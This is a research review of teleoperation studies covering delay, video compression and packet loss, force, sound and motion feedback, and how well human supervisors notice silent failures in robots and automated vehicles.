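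Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, varied delay and picture quality together. Twenty-five people drove a simulated car through situations that an automated vehicle might be unable to handle, such as roadworks and a faulty level crossing. The researchers added 100 or 300 milliseconds of delay and limited the video to 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. Each person also drove once with no added delay and video at 9,000 kilobits per second. Even without added delay, the equipment took about 413 milliseconds to show a driver the result of a steering movement, so the total delays in the other drives were roughly 500 and 700 milliseconds.

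The longer delay made people reverse their steering more often. Their crash rate was 2.29 times as high with 300 milliseconds added as with 100, but crashes were rare and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, which includes both a modest reduction and a large increase. With 300 milliseconds added, average speed was equivalent to the best case to within 2 km/h when the video ran at 2,000 kilobits per second, but not when it ran at 500. The best case already had 413 milliseconds of delay, so these results don't show how people would have driven with almost none.

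Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe heart measurements as the most sensitive sign of the operator's strain. However, in their results table, both heart rate and the interval between heartbeats increase with delay. These can't both be right, because a faster heart has shorter intervals, so the finding needs checking before anyone bases a warning system on it.

In *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System* (2025), Lim, Hwang and colleagues had 20 people make a simulated double lane change between cones at seven delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. They put the limit for effective teleoperation at 300 milliseconds. The average distance from the ideal path was about the same at that delay as with no delay. It first differed significantly from the no-delay result at 500 milliseconds, and at 900 it was nearly four times as large.

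The drivers took 5.4 seconds without delay and 6.6 seconds at 300 milliseconds, but then sped up again as the delay grew further. The summary table gives 3.4 seconds at 900 milliseconds. This looks like a misprint, because the times for the three groups in the sample average about 5.4 seconds. Lim and colleagues interpret the return to normal speed as drivers putting arrival ahead of safety. Drivers may also have stopped slowing down because it no longer helped.

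*Operating in the Unknown* (Jernberg and Andersson, 2025) compares four Swedish experiments. In three, a total of 114 people drove a simulator through town and countryside, meeting hazards such as a child who ran out from behind a bus. Total delays ranged from 74 to 289 milliseconds. In two of these experiments, people felt significantly less in control at the longest delay, but their driving was not much worse. In the fourth, 18 people drove a real vehicle around a test track with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 milliseconds. Preliminary results show that delays of around 500 milliseconds made people rate the task as more demanding and their own performance as worse.

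Jernberg and Andersson also report that earlier literature treats continuous driving as impossible with delays above 700 milliseconds. That claim seems too strong. Liu, Kwak and colleagues, in *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, cite earlier work for the same figure, but only as the point beyond which delay substantially affects driving. The Munich participants drove with a total delay of about 700 milliseconds, and Lim's participants reached the end of the course with 900, though they did not drive well enough for a public road.

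Real networks usually get worse in several ways at once. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, imitated this in a simulator in which another vehicle cut in front of the remotely driven car. On the good link, the round-trip delay was under 50 milliseconds. On the bad link, it averaged 300 milliseconds and varied by 100 either way, and 2 percent of the data packets were lost. The share of strong steering inputs rose from 55 percent on the good link to 76 percent on the bad one, and the count of lane invasions rose from 14.7 to 23.8 even before the other vehicle cut in. The 51 participants were passengers. Six trained staff did all the driving, so the results may partly reflect their habits. The design also can't separate the effect of delay from the effects of variation and lost packets.

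### Compression, lost packets and dropouts

When a network has too little capacity for a video feed, the picture must be either late or blurred. If a camera produces 15 megabits of video a second and the link can carry only 5, each second of video takes three seconds to send, and the picture falls two seconds further behind each time. Compressing the video to 5 megabits a second stops the backlog from growing, but it discards detail.

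Wang and colleagues' surgical system made this adjustment when capacity fell. The ratings they collected give little support to their conclusion that delay affects surgeons more than a loss of image clarity does. Cutting the link from 15–20 megabits per second to 1–5 raised the average rating of time pressure by 2.8 points, while the largest increase in any rating from extra delay was 2.0 points, for effort. At 700 kilobits per second, surgeons had so much trouble identifying tissue that the researchers could not run the tasks. None of the delays they tried had such a severe effect.

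They also tested whether surgeons could stop bleeding through a compressed picture. One surgeon tore a vein or an artery, and another, who did not know where the tear was, had to close it. All the repairs succeeded at 1–5 megabits per second, but torn veins took more time and effort to close than torn arteries. Blood pooled around the vein and hid the hole, especially when the picture was unclear, whereas blood spraying from an artery showed the surgeon roughly where to look. Compression may therefore do the most harm when the signs of a problem are already faint.

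Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe a driving experiment in which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) measured reaction times at different levels of video compression. Higher settings remove more detail. At a setting of 36, participants began to feel that the picture and their own performance were worse, although their measured performance had not dropped significantly. At 44 and 50, they reacted significantly more slowly and judged the picture unsuitable for remote driving.

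Networks can also lose data. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service*, Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh (2026) had 15 engineering students transfer pegs between poles in a surgical simulator. Their software delayed the students' commands, discarded some of the packets carrying them, or cut the command link for up to three seconds at a time. With a normal link, each transfer took 22.1 seconds on average.

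| Problem with the command link | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet loss (10, 30 or 50 percent) | 24.4 s | 26.6 s | 36.2 s |
| Delay (averaging 100, 300 or 500 ms) | 27.1 s | 34.1 s | 47.9 s |
| Dropouts (10, 30 or 50 percent loss) | 28.9 s | 47.4 s | 64.3 s |

Packet loss did less harm than dropouts that lost the same share of the data. Dropouts stopped the instrument completely. The console sent about 1,000 small movement commands a second, so during packet loss the instrument still moved, but not as far as the hand, and the students made up the difference by repositioning their hands more often.

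Severe delay caused the most errors, at 75. The medium dropout setting, with frequent, unpredictable breaks of up to a second, caused 67, compared with 37 at the severe dropout setting, where the breaks were longer but steadier. Delay also caused the most failures, such as dropping a peg where nobody could pick it up. The success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about 92 percent with delays of both 300 and 500 milliseconds. These figures probably understate the effects of a bad network, because the researchers did not impair the video.

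### Why the limits disagree

Some of the reported delays cover only part of the control loop. The delay given as 300 milliseconds in the Munich experiment was really about 700. Nankaku's 100 milliseconds includes the network and video processing but not the robot's mechanical delay, which was usually under 100 milliseconds but could still have been large by comparison. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports that, on a real car, the network and steering mechanism together took up to 750 milliseconds to carry out a steering command, and the video had a separate delay. The researchers considered the car safe only below 20 km/h, a speed at which it would travel 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds.

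The total delay in the loop may matter more than where it occurs. According to Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, Luck and colleagues (2006) delayed one direction of the link to an unmanned ground vehicle at a time and found that the direction made no difference to the results. It is therefore reasonable to compare studies by total delay, but only when the researchers measured it.

A varying delay can impair driving more than a longer constant one. Liu and colleagues had 11 people drive a one-tenth-scale car around a track with no delay, with a constant delay of 358 milliseconds, and with a varying delay that averaged about 95 milliseconds. The researchers modelled the varying delay on measurements from a mobile network, where the longest delay they recorded was 358 milliseconds. The constant delay raised lap times by half and doubled lane errors, while the varying delay doubled lap times and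 tripled lane errors. Drivers said they could not tell whether a command had taken effect or where the car really was.

Other experiments, however, give mixed evidence. Neumeier's participants did not consistently drive worse when the delay varied, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies disagreed about the effects of small variations. The pattern of variation probably matters, because a delay that drifts slowly is easier to adapt to than one that changes from frame to frame.

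Skill also affects these limits. In Korte's experiment, experienced operators of remote machines did substantially better than novices. Ordinary driving experience helped Lim's participants less. Without delay, those with more than ten years' experience strayed about a third less from the path than those with one to four years, but with a 900-millisecond delay the two groups were almost equally inaccurate. The most experienced group had only four people, so this is weak evidence at best.

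People can also protect their accuracy by slowing down, as Korte's participants did when they paused between movements. An experiment may therefore miss the harm if it measures only accuracy, or exaggerate it if it measures only time. An automatic controller that can't adapt this way may fail much more suddenly. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026), a lane-keeping program steered a simulated car from delayed video in 180 runs. It kept its lane reliably below a one-way delay of 150 milliseconds, but its completion rate collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds. The program's limits are therefore a poor guide to how much delay a human driver can tolerate.

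Finally, researchers use the word "limit" for different kinds of result:

| Study | Suggested limit | What the limit rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Nankaku and colleagues | 100 ms | No significant slowing between 70 and 100 ms |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 ms | Gradual decline, and students' judgement of safety |
| Lim and colleagues | 300 ms | Rising path error, significant from 500 ms |
| Wang and colleagues | 320 ms | Longest delay tested |
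| Korte and colleagues | 1,500–2,000 ms | Change to moving and pausing |

None of these results establishes a boundary between safe and unsafe operation. To set one, a regulator would first have to decide how much extra time or error is tolerable in a particular task.

### Whether delay is still the bottleneck

Some researchers think that the search for tolerable delays has become less important. Varga and Haidegger's *Teleoperation Bottlenecks* starts from the "teleoperation paradox", which is that remote operation remains uncommon after more than six decades of research. Engineers have usually blamed the network. But by their figures, 5G mobile networks have delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds and can carry 50 to 300 megabits per second from the vehicle. Remote driving needs 20 to 80 megabits per second. If the network is good enough and operators still struggle, the main obstacle must be something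 else.

They locate it in the operator's own work of maintaining situation awareness, choosing an action and carrying it out. Cutting an already short delay helps little with any of these, while training, clearer displays or partial automation might help a lot. To illustrate this, they had five people guide a loop along a wire with a surgical robot whose round-trip delay was under 20 milliseconds. Performance still varied strongly with experience. Force feedback generally helped the experienced participants but gave novices more to cope with.

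This shows that skill matters when delay is negligible, but not that it matters more than delay, because nobody in the study worked with a longer delay. Varga and Haidegger also acknowledge that their observations are only qualitative. Their table of requirements is less favourable to 5G than their conclusion. It lists a requirement of under 10 milliseconds for the force-feedback loop in telesurgery and under 20 for the delay in commands to a remote car, while 5G's range is 10 to 50. It also lists rare long delays as one of today's main bottlenecks for driving.

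Their case also depends on favourable network conditions. *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2024) cites Zhang, who points out that commercial 5G networks mainly improve downloads, while a remotely driven car has to upload its video. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues add that 5G coverage in Germany is still inadequate for connected vehicles. Even a network that performs well on average can fail when an operator needs to brake.

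The Munich experiment supports part of Varga and Haidegger's argument. Its 413-millisecond delay arose on a single workstation with no mobile network, so a faster network would not have removed it. But delay from cameras, computers and screens makes the picture just as late as the same delay from a network.

Nankaku found that experienced surgeons with a delay of 100 to 150 milliseconds performed about as well as novices with none, so a delay of that size roughly cancelled the advantage of their experience. This is a crude estimate because it is based on five experienced surgeons, but it suggests that both skill and delay matter. Varga and Haidegger are probably right that cutting a few milliseconds from the delay on a good connection would achieve little, but their evidence doesn't show that delay has stopped being a problem, especially on connections that vary.

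### Noticing a delay and noticing a fault

Delay can be harder to notice than blur because a late picture can look normal. In the Swedish simulator experiments, the researchers did not tell 88 of the participants that the delay would change between drives. Only three said they thought it had changed, and two of those competed in online racing. Others noticed that something was different but blamed stiff brakes, sensitive steering or their own tiredness. Some people driving the real vehicle thought the wind had picked up at the test track.

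These participants failed to recognise a problem with the link even though they were driving the whole time. If an operator can mistake a slow link for bad brakes, they might also make the reverse mistake. The experiments didn't test that, because the brakes always worked. No one asked the participants to look for faults, so people who expected one might have done better.

Han's team reported that after the other vehicle cut in, operators on the good link spread their gaze more widely than before, while those on the bad link narrowed it. Delay might therefore harm noticing, since an operator who looks at less of the scene might miss trouble elsewhere. But the researchers extracted 1,422 measures and reported a selection of those that differed between the two links. Even if the link affected none of them, about 71 measures would pass the usual 5 percent test by chance. The results for steering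 and lane invasions passed a much stricter test, but the gaze results did not.

Zhang's students could detect a failed link by making small movements during dropouts to see whether the instrument responded. A supervisor may not be able to test the link this way, because someone who is only watching an automated car sends no commands. A frozen picture also looks much the same as live video of a car waiting at a junction.

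These experiments tested how people who were already in control responded to events at the remote site, involving children, torn veins and other drivers. The machine kept obeying their commands, though sometimes late or incompletely. The experiments therefore can't confirm or refute the prediction that delay does little to hide a slow fault from someone who is watching. A company that keeps its delay below every limit in the table still can't tell from these results whether its staff would notice that a car had begun to drive badly.

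## Experiments on missing touch, sound and motion

Delay and compression affect the video, but a remote supervisor also loses touch, sound and motion. Experiments on these senses usually compare people who have a cue with people who don't, so they test both the effect of losing the cue and the benefit of restoring it. Most measure how well people control the machine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) instead ran an experiment in which it made the machine fail and recorded how people responded.

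### Touch

Surgeons who have to judge force by eye watch how much the tissue stretches when an instrument pulls it or dents when the instrument presses it. With experience, they learn how much force corresponds to a given deformation. *Visual Haptic Feedback for Training of Robotic Suturing* describes this as a skill that takes considerable practice and notes that beginners commonly use too much force.

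Surgeons can judge force by sight only if it visibly changes something. A surgical thread stretches little before it snaps, so it can look much the same at a safe tension as at a dangerous one. Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* that steady forces are also hard to see. An instrument that holds an organ aside may pull steadily for many minutes, and if it is outside the camera's view, the surgeon has no visual cue. The camera image also doesn't show how stiff tissue is unless something presses on it. *Tactile Perception Technologies and Their Applications in Minimally Invasive Surgery* gives sensing such invisible properties and preventing damage as the two main reasons for force feedback.

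The da Vinci 5, which the American company Intuitive Surgical launched in 2024, measures force directly with sensors at the instrument's tip. The sensors detect pushes and pulls in three directions, which the console reproduces at the surgeon's hands at a low, medium or high setting. The console doesn't reproduce texture or the squeeze of the instrument's jaws. Users typically can't feel less than 0.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-gram object, according to Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*.

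Servais and colleagues randomly assigned 29 surgeons with little robotic experience to work with or without touch feedback. Each surgeon did seven stitching exercises four times, on artificial models and pig tissue, and everyone worked without feedback the first time. The feedback group made half as many errors, an average of 0.44 compared with 0.88. Of the seven types of error, only broken and frayed threads were significantly less common with feedback. That makes sense if touch mainly supplied information about tension that the picture lacked.

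The feedback group also used less force, averaging 1.96 newtons compared with 2.53, but most of this 0.57-newton difference may have been there from the start. In the first run, before anyone had feedback, the same group averaged 2.28 newtons and the other group 2.73. The result for errors is more convincing because the groups' initial error counts did not differ significantly. However, staff counted the errors as they happened, and nobody checked whether two observers would have counted the same number.

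Three other comparisons also found lower forces with feedback. The figures for Miller's study come from the review *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*.

| Study | Task | Force without feedback | Force with feedback | Listed affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servais and colleagues | Stitching by novices | 2.53 N (mean) | 1.96 N | Hospitals and Intuitive Surgical |
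| Miller, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of haptic feedback on applied intracorporeal forces* | Drawing a circle as lightly as possible | 6.43 N (median maximum) | 3.57 N | Universities |
| Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* | Moving grains of puffed rice | 2.14 N (mean grip) | 0.63 N | University |
| Kneuertz and colleagues | Chest operations on patients | 1.79 N (median) | 1.32 N at the high setting | Hospitals and Intuitive Surgical |

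Kneuertz and colleagues used the robot's own records of 444 operations by 73 surgeons, who had done a median of 592 earlier operations with da Vinci robots. The surgeons chose their own settings, so those who preferred the high setting may have been gentler anyway. The records contain no patient outcomes. To suggest what the lower forces might mean for patients, the researchers cite an experiment on dogs in which grips above 2 newtons caused more damage to the lungs and liver. But their figures exclude grip, so they can't be compared directly with the dog experiment.

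*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* reports a much larger effect in rectal surgery, where median peak force fell from 36.19 newtons to 10.06 with feedback, but it included few operations without feedback. Kneuertz and colleagues report that the robot doesn't quantify force above 6.5 newtons, so a peak of 36 newtons is hard to interpret.

*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combines the results of 56 studies, with 768 participants in total. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Values above 0.8 count as large. Haptic feedback reduced force overall (g = 0.83), and the reduction was larger among people with no surgical training (g = 0.98). Among experienced surgeons the effect was 0.15, with a confidence interval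 that included zero (−0.18 to 0.47).

This suggests that experienced surgeons can already judge much of the force by eye. Kneuertz's experienced surgeons did use less force at higher settings. But Bergholz and colleagues included only studies that directly compared people with and without feedback and controlled for practice, so their result deserves more weight, even though it rests on just ten observations of experienced surgeons.

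Bergholz and colleagues also looked at success rates, which mostly measured how often people correctly identified tissue by pressing on it. Feedback improved these rates, with an effect size of 0.80. Of the surgical experiments, these come closest to measuring whether people notice a problem, because a hidden lump, like a hidden fault, may not show in the picture. But the results varied so widely that the researchers would expect a new study's effect to fall anywhere from −1.36 to 2.96, so feedback might make people worse at some of these tasks. Finding a lump in a patient also doesn't show that a surgeon would notice a failing robot.

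### Force feedback over a delayed link

Force feedback is harder in telesurgery because the force pushes the hand that controls the robot. When the instrument presses on tissue, the tissue's resistance comes back as a push on the handle. That push moves the surgeon's hand slightly, and the robot copies the movement.

Without delay, the tissue feels like a spring, which returns at most the energy the hand puts into it. With a delay, the surgeon feels the force from an earlier position. That position is shallower than the current one while the hand moves in and deeper while it moves out, so the handle pushes back too weakly on the way in and too strongly on the way out. The hand therefore gets back more energy than it put in, and the handle's motors supply the difference. If nothing absorbs the extra energy, the hand and instrument bounce harder with each cycle.

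A simple model shows how much delay is too much. Suppose the instrument stays in contact with tissue of stiffness *k* while the hand swings with amplitude *A* and angular frequency *ω*. The round-trip delay is *T*, and *b* is the damping, or resistance to movement, of the hand and handle. In each cycle:

energy added by the delay = π*kA*² sin(*ωT*)

energy absorbed by damping = π*bωA*²

The bouncing grows when the delay adds more energy than the damping absorbs. If *ωT* is small, sin(*ωT*) is close to *ωT*, and the condition for stability is approximately:

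*b* > *kT*

For example, with a damping of 5 newton-seconds per metre and soft tissue that pushes back with 1 newton for each centimetre of movement, the link becomes unstable at a round-trip delay of about 50 milliseconds. Against something five times as stiff, the limit is about 10 milliseconds. The fibre-optic link in Bartlett's cadaver operations added 28 milliseconds, so it would be stable in the first case but not the second. These values are illustrative, and a surgeon who grips the handle tightly changes both its damping and its stiffness.

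The move-and-wait strategy that Ferrell's operators used may not work with delayed force feedback, because the delayed force can push the surgeon's hand while the surgeon is trying to hold it still. Engineers can add damping, but this makes the handle sluggish and small contacts harder to feel. They can also weaken the force. In this model, reducing it to a fifth allows five times as much delay, but a 2-newton pull then feels like 0.4 newtons, less than da Vinci 5 users can typically detect.

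Showing the force on a screen avoids the instability, because a coloured bar doesn't push the operator's hand. *How does the modality of delivering force feedback influence the performance* reviews experiments in which the display was green below 4 newtons, yellow from 4 to 6 and red above 6. *Tactile Perception Technologies and Their Applications in Minimally Invasive Surgery* summarises a study by Reiley and colleagues in which people without robotic experience benefited more from seeing the force than practitioners did. The da Vinci 5 results come from surgery without a long-distance link, so they don't show that force feedback would work as well in telesurgery.

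The remote driving station in *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* has a small motor that pulls the steering wheel back to the centre like a spring. The station can generate this force itself, so network delay can't make it unstable. This may make the car easier to control, but the wheel would feel normal even if the car's real steering were pulling to one side, so the driver may be no more likely to notice the fault.

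Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues (2024), in *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*, compared driving in a real car with driving it remotely, and studied the effect of force in the steering wheel. Remote drivers needed less steering force and a weaker return to the centre. They drove more slowly, strayed further from their lane and reversed their steering more often. Remote driving differs from ordinary driving in many other ways, so the missing steering feel may explain little of these differences.

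### Sound

Pilots who fly drones beyond their line of sight usually have no live sound from the aircraft, according to UNSW's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019). Williams's FAA experiment, reported in *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (2012), tested whether sound would help pilots respond to failures. Thirty-two people each flew a simulated unmanned aircraft for about 40 minutes, using a control station with a moving map and numerical readings.

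Williams divided 32 people into eight equal groups based on three factors. Half the participants had between 73 and 3,000 hours of experience flying manned aircraft, and half had never piloted one. Half monitored an aircraft that followed its route automatically, while the others clicked buttons to change its heading and altitude. Half had only the visual display, while the others also heard engine noise and, when something failed, a beeping alarm.

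Each flight had four failures, which affected either the engine or the heading control. When the engine failed, the engine speed reading turned red once it fell below 2,000 revolutions per minute. When the heading control failed, the aircraft drifted off course, and the heading reading turned red once it was 10 degrees out. Participants who had sound also heard the alarm at these points. All participants were supposed to respond by pressing a "recovery" button.

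Everyone with sound responded to the engine failure within five seconds, but four of the 16 people without it did not. Williams reported a p-value of 0.033 from a chi-squared test. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.10, so the result is suggestive but not strong.

Sound did not improve responses to heading failures. Three of the eight pilots without sound saw the heading drift and pressed the button before the warning appeared. None of the eight pilots with sound did so, and neither did any of the non-pilots. Williams suggests that expecting an alarm made pilots wait. Some pilots and non-pilots had clearly noticed the drift early, because they moved the cursor over the button and then waited for the warning. Button presses therefore undercount the people who noticed. The difference between the two pilot groups is also only weak evidence that sound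 made pilots wait (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.20).

Williams thinks sound may have made no difference to heading failures because participants were already watching the heading, especially when they were steering. They had less reason to watch the engine speed. This fits the idea that sound is most useful to someone who is looking elsewhere.

But every participant who heard the engine also had the alarm, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. We can therefore learn little from it about silent failures, unless the engine noise was responsible. In that case, a live microphone might help a remote supervisor notice a fault that the machine had not detected.

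The level of automation had no significant effect on responses to engine failures or on how well people spotted other aircraft. Williams had expected people to become complacent when the aircraft flew itself. Forty minutes may have been too short for that to happen, although he cites an earlier experiment in which complacency appeared after 20 minutes. The task was also simple, and the participants knew which failures might occur. People in the automated condition reported less time pressure.

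Pilots were no better than non-pilots at spotting traffic or judging the direction of their starting point, but they followed the route more closely when they controlled the aircraft themselves. The aircraft started about 3 degrees off course, and several non-pilots never corrected the error. Williams finds it hard to believe that they hadn't noticed it. One pilot, however, zoomed in on the map to follow the route precisely and missed an aircraft that came too close.

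Participants generally rated the control station as less complex when they had sound, except pilots whose aircraft flew itself. But they did not find it significantly easier to identify failures. An interface may therefore seem simpler to people without making them better at noticing faults.

### Motion and presence

Remote drivers usually can't feel the vehicle accelerate, so they have to judge its acceleration from the video. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), remote drivers with 2,000 to 2,500 kilometres of experience reported that it was hard to pull away at the right rate. Their screens displayed the acceleration as a partial substitute for feeling it.

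Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues tested how motion, sound and vibration affect remote driving. Participants liked the combination of all three best. Sound and vibration improved their sense of speed, and motion helped them feel the road surface. With motion, they reversed the throttle more often when they met disturbances at low speed, which suggests they were responding to what they felt. But motion did not significantly improve their driving in a more dynamic test.

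Feeling the road surface might help a driver notice a flat tyre or a damaged wheel, but extra throttle movements aren't evidence that the driver would recognise either fault.

Head-mounted displays are meant to strengthen telepresence by surrounding operators with the remote scene and letting them look around by turning their heads. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gafert and colleagues in which 16 people drove a miniature vehicle while wearing a headset. The experiment compared two versions of the display, one with all the information that earlier research had recommended and one that was simpler. Both versions used the headset, so the comparison can't show whether a headset is better than a monitor.

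Operators who feel more present don't necessarily notice more. An operator who turns their head to look into a side street may miss a pedestrian in front of the car or a message about another vehicle. To measure hazard detection, researchers would need to place hazards in different directions and record which ones operators noticed and how quickly.

Headsets can also cause simulator sickness, a form of motion sickness with symptoms such as nausea, dizziness and eye strain. A common explanation is that the wearer sees movement that the inner ear doesn't sense. Delay can add to this conflict. If a remote camera turns to follow the operator's head and the picture arrives 300 milliseconds late, a head turning at 100 degrees per second is 30 degrees ahead of the picture. A station can avoid that lag by receiving panoramic video and choosing the visible part locally, although the video still arrives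 late. A moving seat may reduce the conflict if its motion matches the picture, but can make it worse if it doesn't. Sickness can also bias experiments, because if the people who feel ill drop out, the results describe only those who tolerate the headset.

### Whether more sensation is always better

Only Williams's experiment tested how people responded to faults in the machine itself. Sound seemed to help with engine failures but not heading failures. Force feedback mainly helped people control how hard they pulled, although it also helped them identify tissue they could not judge by sight. In remote driving, motion and vibration improved the driver's experience more clearly than their performance.

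Extra sensory feedback can also burden people, as it did the novices in Varga and Haidegger's five-person experiment. Bergholz and colleagues, however, found that inexperienced people benefited most from force feedback. Their evidence is much stronger, but both findings could be right if a cue helps with simple movements and distracts people during harder ones.

Whether a cue can reveal a fault also depends on where it comes from. The remote-driving station with the artificial steering feel plays sound from a microphone beside the driver's seat in the car and reproduces the vehicle's vibrations, so the operator could hear or feel a grinding wheel bearing. If the station instead generated engine noise from the car's reported speed, the operator might judge speed better but would not hear the bearing.

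## Experiments on noticing when automation fails

Most experiments on delay and missing sensory information use a machine that responds correctly to its operator. Williams's simulated drone did fail, but a reading turned red once the fault had developed. In a silent failure, the supervisor gets no such signal. Researchers have studied silent failures by having people watch a robot that makes mistakes, and by having drivers sit in a simulated automated car that misses a hazard or drifts off course.

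### A robot arm that makes mistakes

In *The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Krishnan and Li, 2023), 13 people used a robot arm to sort coloured objects into matching boxes, watching it through two camera views on a monitor. Under shared control, the person moved the arm close to an object with a hand-held controller, then pressed a button to make the robot grasp or place it. Under supervisory control, the robot did the whole task in a planned order, while the person confirmed its actions and corrected its errors.

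In the first round the robot made no errors. The task took an average of 44 seconds under supervisory control, 83 under shared control and 116 under manual control, and 12 of the 13 participants liked supervisory control best. But under supervisory control they looked at the objects or the inset camera view for only 48 percent of the task, compared with 63 percent under shared control and 71 percent under manual control. Their arms were mostly at rest, and their comments suggested that this left them less ready to take over. Human-factors researchers call this being "out of the loop", when a person who has stopped acting on a process gradually loses track of it and is then slower to notice trouble and worse at dealing with it.

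In the second round, the robot made one to three errors in each run of six actions. It chose the wrong object or box, missed its grasp, or put an object down in the wrong spot. People had to catch each error before the action finished, because they could not undo it afterwards. Seven of the 78 runs under supervisory control failed, as did five of the 78 under shared control.

The three error rates were equally common, so the robot made 156 errors under each kind of control. If each failed run contained a single missed error, people caught about 95 percent of the errors even under supervisory control. The figure could be higher, because participants' own mistakes may have caused some of the failures. Some participants felt better able to detect errors under shared control, but a difference of two failed runs is far too small to show whether they were right.

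A robotaxi operator would probably not do as well. Lin's participants met at least one error in every run, and each run was short. The robot also asked for approval, so they knew when to look, whereas a driverless car makes most of its decisions without asking anyone. Lin and colleagues timed whole runs rather than the moment of noticing, so we can't tell from their results how much of any delay came from noticing an error and how much from correcting it.

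When errors were frequent, however, five of the 13 participants still preferred supervisory control, and five preferred to work by hand. One explained that with more automation, "I can focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". People may therefore look away from a machine they know to be faulty if its errors are easy to fix.

People can also accept a wrong answer while paying attention. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2008) in which an automated aid diagnosed faults in a simulated process. The aid improved fault diagnosis and performance on a second task, but when it gave a wrong diagnosis, about half of the participants followed it. A silent failure may be even easier to accept, since the absence of an alarm implies that there is nothing to diagnose.

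Manzey's participants also did worse when they returned to manual work after using the highest level of automation. The researchers recommended medium levels wherever operators need to keep their manual skills. This makes sense because someone who still makes some of the decisions has to follow what the machine is doing and gets regular practice. But with a reliable robot, Lin's shared control took nearly twice as long as supervisory control. An operating company that chose shared control would work more slowly every day in exchange for better performance on the rare day when the automation fails.

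### Feeling aware of hazards

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone at Cranfield University. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles approached from roughly 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, fast enough to cover that distance in just over three seconds.

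Participants watched four camera views, wore a vibrating vest with the screens off, or had both the views and the vest. The vest vibrated at a point on the body corresponding to each vehicle's direction. After each trial, participants reported how many vehicles had approached and from where, then rated their own situation awareness, with higher scores meaning greater awareness.

| Vehicle monitored | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
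|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |

The study's text gives a total of 23.69 for the car with both screens and vest, but the component scores add up to 25.45, the figure in the results table, so 23.69 is probably a copying error.

Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car. Participants reported lower awareness and a higher workload, perhaps because the other drones could come from 14 positions at three heights, while the cars could come from eight positions on the ground. The vest also used a more complicated code for the drone, so the experiment can't show how much of the difficulty came from the airspace. Still, someone who can monitor a given number of cars may not be able to monitor as many aircraft.

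The comparison between screens and vest is harder to interpret. People whose screens were off rated their awareness higher than people whose screens were on, even though those without screens could know only about the vehicles the vest announced. The Cranfield researchers cite earlier work in which this kind of questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their knowledge. They analysed the ratings but not how accurately participants reported the hazards.

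The experiment included no silent failures. A sound announced the start of every encounter, and the simulation always had the other vehicles' positions. On a real vehicle, the vest would depend on the vehicle's sensors and would stay still if they missed something. A supervisor who had come to rely on it might then feel well informed during a failure that the vest couldn't signal. The experiment is good evidence that touch can make monitoring feel clearer, but it doesn't show whether touch would help anyone catch a mistake by the automation.

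### Silent failures in the driver's seat

Experiments on people inside automated cars test silent failures more directly. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), participants supervised a simulated car as it steered around a bend. At some point in each 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little. The error ranged from negligible to large enough to require rapid action. Participants had to keep the car within the road edges, and took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

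Drivers took over before the failure began in 2.5 percent of trials, a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. They took over in 85.6 percent of the remaining trials. The other 14.4 percent are not all misses, because some failures were so mild that the trial ended before the driver needed to respond.

Reaction times became longer and more variable as the failures became gentler, which fits Bainbridge's point that gradual decline is hard to spot. A gentle failure leaves more time before the car reaches the edge of the road, but drivers use some of that time before acting. In some trials participants also had to listen for target letters, and this mental load affected their responses. Mole and colleagues built a model from these results, and it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. They stress that average reaction times can be misleading. If most drivers respond in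 one second and a few take four, the average may look safe even though the slow responses end in a crash.

In the second experiment, Wang, He and colleagues (2026, *From Awareness to Intent*) put 48 drivers in a moving simulator with a wide view of the road. Each driver met six silent failures, in which the car missed a hazard such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue to it such as the parked vehicle, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds beforehand.

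Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about 15 percent. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds. It was about a second longer when the hazard was visible from the start than when something hid it, and about 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day. Three-quarters of the drivers had an experimental display of what the car had detected or planned to do, so these figures don't describe an ordinary automated car. All the drivers had also practised with a silent failure first.

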